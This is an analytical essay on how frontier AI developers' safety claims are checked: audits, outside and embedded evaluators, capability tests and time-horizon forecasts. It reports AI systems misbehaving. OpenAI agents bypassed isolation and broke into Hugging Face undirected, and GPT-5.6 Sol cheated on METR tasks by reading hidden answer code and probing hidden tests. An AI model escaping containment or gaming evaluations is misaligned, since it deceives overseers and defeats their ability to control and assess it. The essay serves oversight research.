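The strongest evidence for the critics is in the appendix that the instruction refers to. It gives five claims that OpenAI can use to show it is protected against a misaligned model, and the first is that the model can't act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, which would be pointless if the requirement covered only autonomous models. To use this claim, OpenAI would have needed tests showing that the model couldn't act by itself, which it said it didn't have. It could have relied on one of the other four claims, such as effective oversight or restricted permissions,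 but it would still have needed evidence.

The wording is also unclear because the instruction concerns internal use and the framework never defines "large-scale". OpenAI could perhaps have argued that it could sell the model without meeting the requirement, as long as few of its own staff used it. That argument would be odd, since OpenAI's engineers depend on its coding models.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release. Five months later, other OpenAI models bypassed the company's isolation measures during the Hugging Face incident. The incident shows that the risk described in the table was real, though not that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

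### Internal audit and independent standards

An internal audit team could have raised the problem earlier. Banks and other large companies have such teams. Their members don't build or sell the product, and they report to the board instead of the managers they check. At an AI developer, auditors could compare the scores in a Capabilities Report with the original records, confirm that staff had carried out the tests described in a Safeguards Report, and check that the filters were switched on.

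Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, the company promises to investigate, and outside auditors regularly check its security controls. But a report depends on someone noticing a problem and being willing to speak up, and the framework doesn't set up a team to look for violations of the release process.

Internal auditors could see confidential material, work at the company's pace and follow a model from training onwards, advantages that developers say outsiders lack. But they would depend on the company for their salaries, and perhaps own its shares. Internal audit is therefore better for catching mistakes than for resisting a chief executive determined to release a model. It also works only if the board understands what the auditors tell it and is prepared to act.

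Internal and external auditors both need a clear standard to check against. If OpenAI's leadership had told its auditors that the GPT-5.3-Codex clause applied only to autonomous models, the auditors could have objected but not overruled the people who wrote the clause. Gallagher suggests following the example of financial accounting in the United States, where companies don't write the rules for their own audits. An independent non-profit writes them, and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit.

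Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objects that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. This is a good argument against fixing test scores in law, but it is less convincing against an independent body of technical experts, which could revise its standards as often as the companies revise theirs. Such a body could also have defined how many critical systems count as "many" before OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer.

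### What outside testers receive before a release

Outside testing is the most established check on developers' claims. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that government institutes in the US and UK, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped test its o3 model. The testers received both early versions and final release candidates. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing in which outsiders use their own methods.

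These testers usually have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks. The periods below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model's help and checked only some by hand.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
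|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Companies often don't disclose how long testers had, so these models may not be typical. None of the periods in the table reaches four weeks. The closest is GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before the release. The periods also show no sign of getting longer, since Apollo had just three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

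An outside tester that finds the evidence inadequate cannot delay a model's launch. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it thought the necessary experiments would take too long to develop, and it was right not to present a hurried test as a clean result. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that assessment.

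Most of this testing also happens too late to affect internal use. For example, an outsider who got Claude Mythos Preview a week before its announcement would have received it at least five weeks after Anthropic's own staff. An early version helps only if the outsider gets it before most employees do, and companies rarely publish the dates when each group got access.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR therefore assessed companies instead of individual releases, using models and information that the companies shared. It examined whether their internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Such a review can cover a model that the company never intends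 to sell, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, but it can miss a model that staff start using after the review ends.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could in principle deal with both problems. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models, including how the company trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match this.

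Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, during difficult negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. It created three levels of access and gave METR the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

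OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four pilot assessments. Two of them are Apollo's review of four safety claims and METR's work on the largest reinforcement learning run. In the third, Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. That makes its work closer to consultancy than to a public check. The terms of three of the agreements differ considerably:

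| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is told | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
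| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on models that are only for internal use |

Many researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restricted than "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read employees' messages to one another on the company's internal Slack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors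 over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, but the pilots are still useful. Transluce will read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training runs and tests, which outsiders rarely see. It takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which requests for access the company refused. Its full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which may be the most valuable part of the arrangement because the committee otherwise depends largely on management for information.

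The ban on publishing results about internal models is more troubling. If Transluce found dangerous tendencies in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the board but not the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users or that the company's evidence for a release is weak, because the public could then find out only after the model is on sale.

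### What embedding cannot show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It was METR's first major report under its agreement with the company. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

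This may be a good reason, because publishing evidence that explains how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. METR was also able to use its right to say that redactions had affected its findings, and the report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't repeat the analysis, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

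Whether METR deserves that trust depends partly on its independence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that refusing payment isn't enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. This is a fair concern, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, as it did with the February risk report. A worse problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that criticises them too often could be dropped.

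Six people also can't follow everything that happens in a company where AI agents do much of the work. Embedding helps evaluators choose where to look, but they can still check only a sample of the records, so they may miss misconduct.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, exaggerates what METR can do. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who work for the state and can demand documents and order the bank to change its practices. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a commitment, and Anthropic says it can't veto such a finding. But METR couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model anyway.

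## How can an evaluation be built for a capability that no model has yet?

Internal and external reviewers of a release decision depend on tests designed months earlier, and a test can go from far too hard to far too easy in about a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

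The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors were as common in Tier 4 as in the whole collection, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would still have scored about 58% on the original set.

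Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation in which a model has to find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in early September. Astra was tested with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like comparison. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that switching to a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts raised Astra's score by 37 points, to 99.9%, on the same day.

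Neither test measures a dangerous capability, but tests of hacking have followed a similar course. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises of AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If a developer had started writing such exercises at the first sign of success and taken seven or eight months to finish them, it would have had little time left to use them and no record of earlier failures to compare a high score with.

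### From a feared harm to a test

There is no agreed procedure for building a test of an absent capability. Put together, the methods that developers and government testers use suggest this order:

1. Write down the path from the model to the harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides it into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.
2. Find a step on the path that today's models can't do. If models can already do a step, a test of it gives no warning.
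3. Build tasks around the missing step. Some should be only slightly too hard for the best current model and others much too hard, so that the test stays useful for several generations.
4. Have skilled people attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the model. Their results give the scores a meaning, and their complaints reveal broken tasks.
5. Award partial credit, so that a model that gets halfway scores higher than one that gets nowhere.
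6. Set an alert threshold low enough to leave time for preparing safeguards.
7. Check that the test would detect the capability if a model had it.

Developers won't build a test for a path to harm that nobody has thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Misuse is hard to anticipate partly because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the other software around it.

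The right alert threshold depends on how long the safeguards take and how fast models are improving. If safeguards take *L* months and the measured ability doubles every *D* months, the alert should come at 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the dangerous level. AISI's figures show how sensitive this is to the estimate of *D*. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

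A developer that needs eight months to prepare would set the alert at half the dangerous length on the November estimate. On the February estimate, that alert would leave it less than five months, so it would need to set the alert at just under a third of the dangerous length. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, so even the lower threshold might have been too high. A cautious developer would set the threshold lower still and would have to accept more false alarms.

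### Which dangers can be measured

OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Whether a danger meets these criteria depends partly on whether anyone has done this work, because OpenAI must be able to describe a causal path to the harm and build tests that closely follow it.

The company's treatment of autonomy shows what happens when a vague concern meets these criteria. The first version of its framework had a category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split it into three parts:

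- AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.
- Long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, which is the ability to survive, make copies of itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm.

OpenAI made only self-improvement a Tracked Category. The company could describe a distinct danger, an acceleration too fast for it to oversee, and could define the High threshold fairly concretely, as giving each of its researchers as much help as a good mid-career research engineer would. It made the other two Research Categories because it thought its accounts of how they would lead to harm were not yet mature enough.

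Parts of self-replication are easy to turn into tasks. Testers can ask a model to rent a server, copy a set of files onto it and keep a program running there. It is harder to show that a model that does well on such tasks could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Without that argument, testers can measure the skills but can't say which scores should cause concern.

Other concerns failed for different reasons. Nuclear weapons did not meet the requirement that a risk be measurable, because much of the necessary information is classified. Persuasion is on neither list because OpenAI decided that its risks don't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. A danger that slowly shifts many people's opinions a little is likely to fail a requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, even if researchers can measure it well.

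For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop its account of the danger, work on ways to measure it, conduct periodic reviews, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The framework sets no deadline for producing a test. In February 2026, during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company still had no robust test for long-range autonomy, which it had listed as a Research Category ten months earlier.

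The case for tracking long-range autonomy became much stronger that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. The break-in was close to the cyberattack example in OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework but didn't say what would happen to the Research Categories.

### The UK's simulated network attack

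AISI built The Last Ones to test an ability close to long-range autonomy. AISI's earlier exercises each tested a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. But a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, which models couldn't yet sustain. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

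Human baselines for tasks this long are expensive, and AISI has few of them. In its separate collection of shorter hacking tasks, it timed experts on just over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for them. A model's score on long tasks may be accurate, but the claim that it matches a given number of hours of expert work is much less certain.

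Partial credit made the network a useful test before any model could complete the whole attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average but never finished. If AISI had recorded only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as much weaker models. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10.

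The score for Opus 4.6 therefore gave at most about two months' warning, and only to someone who had chosen a suitable alert threshold. A threshold of 12 steps would have triggered an alert by the time of Opus 4.6, while a threshold of 20 would have triggered one only with Mythos Preview, which could already complete the attack.

The average number of steps can also mislead. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, and the three successful attempts account for 96 of them. The seven failures therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. This suggests that a serious obstacle lies somewhere around the middle of the network, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was sometimes getting past it.

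A simple calculation supports this reading. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that an attempt ended at the first failure. To average 16 steps, a model would need to succeed at each step about 95% of the time, and it would then finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen only about 9% of the time under these assumptions. More likely, some later steps are much harder than the early ones. A model that completes half the steps may therefore have overcome much less than half the difficulty, so testers who want to predict the first complete attack need to know where attempts fail as well as how far they get on average.

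Ten attempts are also too few to estimate reliability precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Two equally good models would often differ by three successes or more, so results on this network alone can't establish that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. Other evidence that it was better comes from Cooling Tower, a second AISI simulated network, which the first version never completed and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

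Both networks are easier to attack than real ones. The model starts with access, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks. This simplicity does little harm when the test is used as an early warning, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. It becomes a problem once models start to succeed, because the test can no longer distinguish models that could beat real defenders from those that couldn't.

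AISI planned harder test networks with active monitoring and real-time responses. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. RAND saw one model build on progress another model had made in the same target system, which saved time and money. Real attackers could do this too, but in a test it gives the later model credit for work it didn't do, so testers have to reset the system between attempts unless they want to study this effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardest test in November suggests that the planned tests may also soon be too easy.

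### Would the test detect the capability?

AISI built the Cooling Tower network to test attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. When Mythos Preview first failed on it, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems it had to get through before reaching the industrial controls. This seemingly reassuring result was therefore not evidence that the model was bad at attacking those controls. Testers could measure that ability by starting some attempts further along, with the earlier steps already done.

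A model can also fail a task because its token budget is too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, for example, each attempt could use 10 million tokens instead of the usual million. The software summarised earlier work when it became too long for the model to read at once, and the model could submit up to 999 answers.

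Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath, a test of command-line work, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is a collection of expert-level questions. The effect was weaker on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each generation's abilities by more than the last, which would make it a poor early warning.

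In half of the main experiment, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. This helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software engineering benchmark, where the model could use the feedback to keep searching. How realistic this feedback is depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen may have to wait weeks for an uncertain answer. Another limitation is that the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems.

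McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting the score against the budget instead of reporting one number. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can flatten it too.

AISI deliberately does the opposite with its shorter hacking tasks, limiting each to 2.5 million tokens. Without this cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The cap also keeps old and new models comparable and the test useful for longer. The resulting scores are useful for following a trend, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker with a large budget could do.

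The most direct way to check a test is to run it on something known to have the capability. When no model has it, skilled people can stand in. If experts working in the same environment can't solve a task, the task may be faulty. The errors in FrontierMath show why such checks matter, because a model with the ability Epoch wanted to measure would have lost marks for correct answers. Researchers can also deliberately hide an ability in a model and see whether their methods find it, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did with password-locked models. This only works for abilities the model already has.

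Neither check works for an ability that people also lack, because there are no experts to measure and perhaps nobody who can write the answers. Developers can instead use questions that experiments have already answered, as OpenAI did when it asked Astra to predict unpublished laboratory results on bat coronaviruses. OpenAI could grade the predictions against those results, but the results couldn't show which score would be dangerous.

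### Defining and measuring AGI itself

A developer might try to measure how close a model is to AGI and tighten its safeguards as the score rises, instead of building a test for each danger. This requires a definition of AGI, but people in the field often argue about AGI without one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes an exchange about Astra on 6 September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of such claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

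Three attempts to define AGI use quite different scales. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates performance from generality, so a system can be superhuman at one task without being general. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system at least matches the median skilled adult, an Expert system matches the top 10% of skilled adults, a Virtuoso system matches the top 1%, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The levels are easy to understand, but to test a system against them, someone still has to choose the tasks that a general system must do.

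*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) adapts its tasks from psychological tests for people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and hearing, each worth up to 10 points, so 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing long-term memories.

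The equal weights are open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for processing speed and zero for storing memories. Its speed still adds nine points to its total, although it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with a range of averages that differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under the strictest of these, a zero in any area makes the whole score zero. On the paper's overall measure, GPT-5 scores about 24%, less than half its score under the simple average.

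Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would score a system separately on ten cognitive faculties instead of giving it a single total. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention, learning and reasoning, and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The score for each faculty would be the percentage of people in a sample that the system outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, and the people and the system would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks should be private, so that no model can have seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.

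Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. In March 2026 the company opened a contest to build some of the missing tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

The main problem with using any of the three scales in a safety review is that a general score doesn't identify a specific danger. If two models both score 57%, one could be able to break into a company network and the other not. The psychological approach of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, and a long attack depends heavily on such agency. Comparing a model with ordinary adults has a similar weakness. A model could outperform 99% of them at problem solving and still be worse than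 a professional hacker, or it could have an unremarkable profile and be excellent at one kind of exploit.

Google DeepMind's researchers largely accept this. They write that cognitive tests can't replace tests of a complete system in the setting where people will use it, and that developers must also measure what a system tends to do. OpenAI had designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity based on hacking tests five days before Huang and Marcus argued about AGI.

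A profile of strengths and weaknesses could still help people design tests for particular dangers. If models fail at several long tasks because they can't retain what they learn, better memory might make several dangerous capabilities possible at once. If the memory score started to rise, a developer would have reason to rerun all of those tests before the next scheduled round.

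## How well do today's measurements predict tomorrow's capabilities?

A developer that reviews its models every six months needs to know how much more capable they could become before the next review. Forecasters often use the time horizon for this, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster than the person does.

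### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR tests models on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that software can score automatically. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

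METR next fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives exactly one half. If *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *H*, and 10% of the time on tasks nine times as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then complete one in ten tasks of 108 hours. That matters for misuse, since an attacker may need only one success.

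But trying again doesn't always help. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve describes success across a collection of tasks, so it doesn't give the odds of success on each task.

METR bases its human times on professionals who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

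### From a trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If growth continues at a steady rate, the horizon after *t* days is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where *H₀* is the starting horizon and *D* is the doubling time in days. Reaching a target horizon *H* therefore takes *D* × log₂(*H*/*H₀*) days.

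Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.8 more doublings. How soon that happens depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had suggested about four months, or 122 days, for progress in 2024. A doubling time of 207 days is close to the original seven months.

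The same formula gives a safety margin. Suppose a developer considers a horizon of 167 hours dangerous and tests its models every six months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold at one review, and its successors' horizons grow for six months before the next. The alert threshold must be below the dangerous level by at least the growth expected in those six months. If safeguards take another six months to build, the margin must cover a year of growth.

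| Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached | Growth in six months | Alert for six-monthly reviews | Alert with six more months for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days | Early January 2027 | 4.1 times | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| 122 days | 463 days | Mid-May 2027 | 2.8 times | 59 hours | 21 hours |
| 207 days | 786 days | Early April 2028 | 1.8 times | 91 hours | 49 hours |

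On the fastest trend, Opus 4.6 had already passed the ten-hour threshold when Anthropic released it. If the slowest trend is right, that threshold would have triggered a warning more than two years before the danger arrived.

An error in the starting horizon changes the forecast date less. If the true value is 20% lower than the estimate, the date moves by about a third of a doubling time, or 39 days if *D* is 122 days. The error matters more for the margin. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, so the true horizon could have been 2.3 times the estimate. To allow for both that error and six months of growth at the middle rate, a developer would need a margin of about 6.4, compared with 2.8 for growth alone.

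### Where the method breaks down

All three dates rest on extrapolation far beyond the tasks METR had tested. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and a working month is more than ten times that long.

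The choice of tasks also affects the apparent rate of progress. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its old collection of tasks and 131 days with the new one, using mostly the same models for both. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their spread of difficulty. A developer using the new doubling time would have set a lower alert threshold, even though the models had not changed.

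Cheating caused a much larger problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

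METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at 122 days per doubling. Counting every cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting those runs as successes raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it didn't do. The best remedy is to repair the faulty tasks and run them again. If there is no time for that, a safety review should use the whole range, which is too wide to show that a model is below a threshold.

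### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

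This allows a rough check of the extrapolation from Opus 4.6. OpenAI began releasing Astra 210 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the formula predicts a horizon of 62 hours with a doubling time of 89 days, 40 hours with 122 days and 24 hours with 207 days. The middle forecast almost exactly matches "about a week" if a working week is 40 hours. The close match is partly luck, because "about a week" is a round figure and METR used different tasks for the two models. The result still supports a doubling time of about four months better than one of seven months.

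Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on tasks like coding by having software reward correct answers. This is much harder when experts disagree about what a good answer is, or when nobody will know for months whether an answer is good.

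A time horizon measured on software tasks can't be applied directly to other work. METR found similar exponential growth in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but the horizons differed a great deal. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

Even within software and AI research, tidy tests may overstate AI capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside two companies. He estimates that the horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The forecasts were 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so the gap would be even larger using the company's own number. METR's use of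 people who are new to each task explains some of the gap, but probably not all, since Naam says this difference in human speed was thought to be at most tenfold.

In a safety review, whether METR's tests or everyday office work is the better comparison depends on the danger. An ambiguous request from a colleague is hard for a model partly because it has to work out what the colleague wants. A hacker can give a model a precise goal and see whether it succeeds, so hacking is closer to METR's tests than to everyday office work.

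### Log-perplexity

Developers can measure a model's time horizon only once it can work as an agent. They can measure log-perplexity earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) and proposed log-perplexity as a common measure of progress.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, convert this to a negative logarithm, and average the results over a long text that the model hasn't seen in training:

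L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% probability would score 0.69. The middle column below converts OpenAI's scores to a typical probability, assuming the usual natural logarithms. The scores and observations come from The Vanguard USA (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

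| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known, but OpenAI expects major new abilities |

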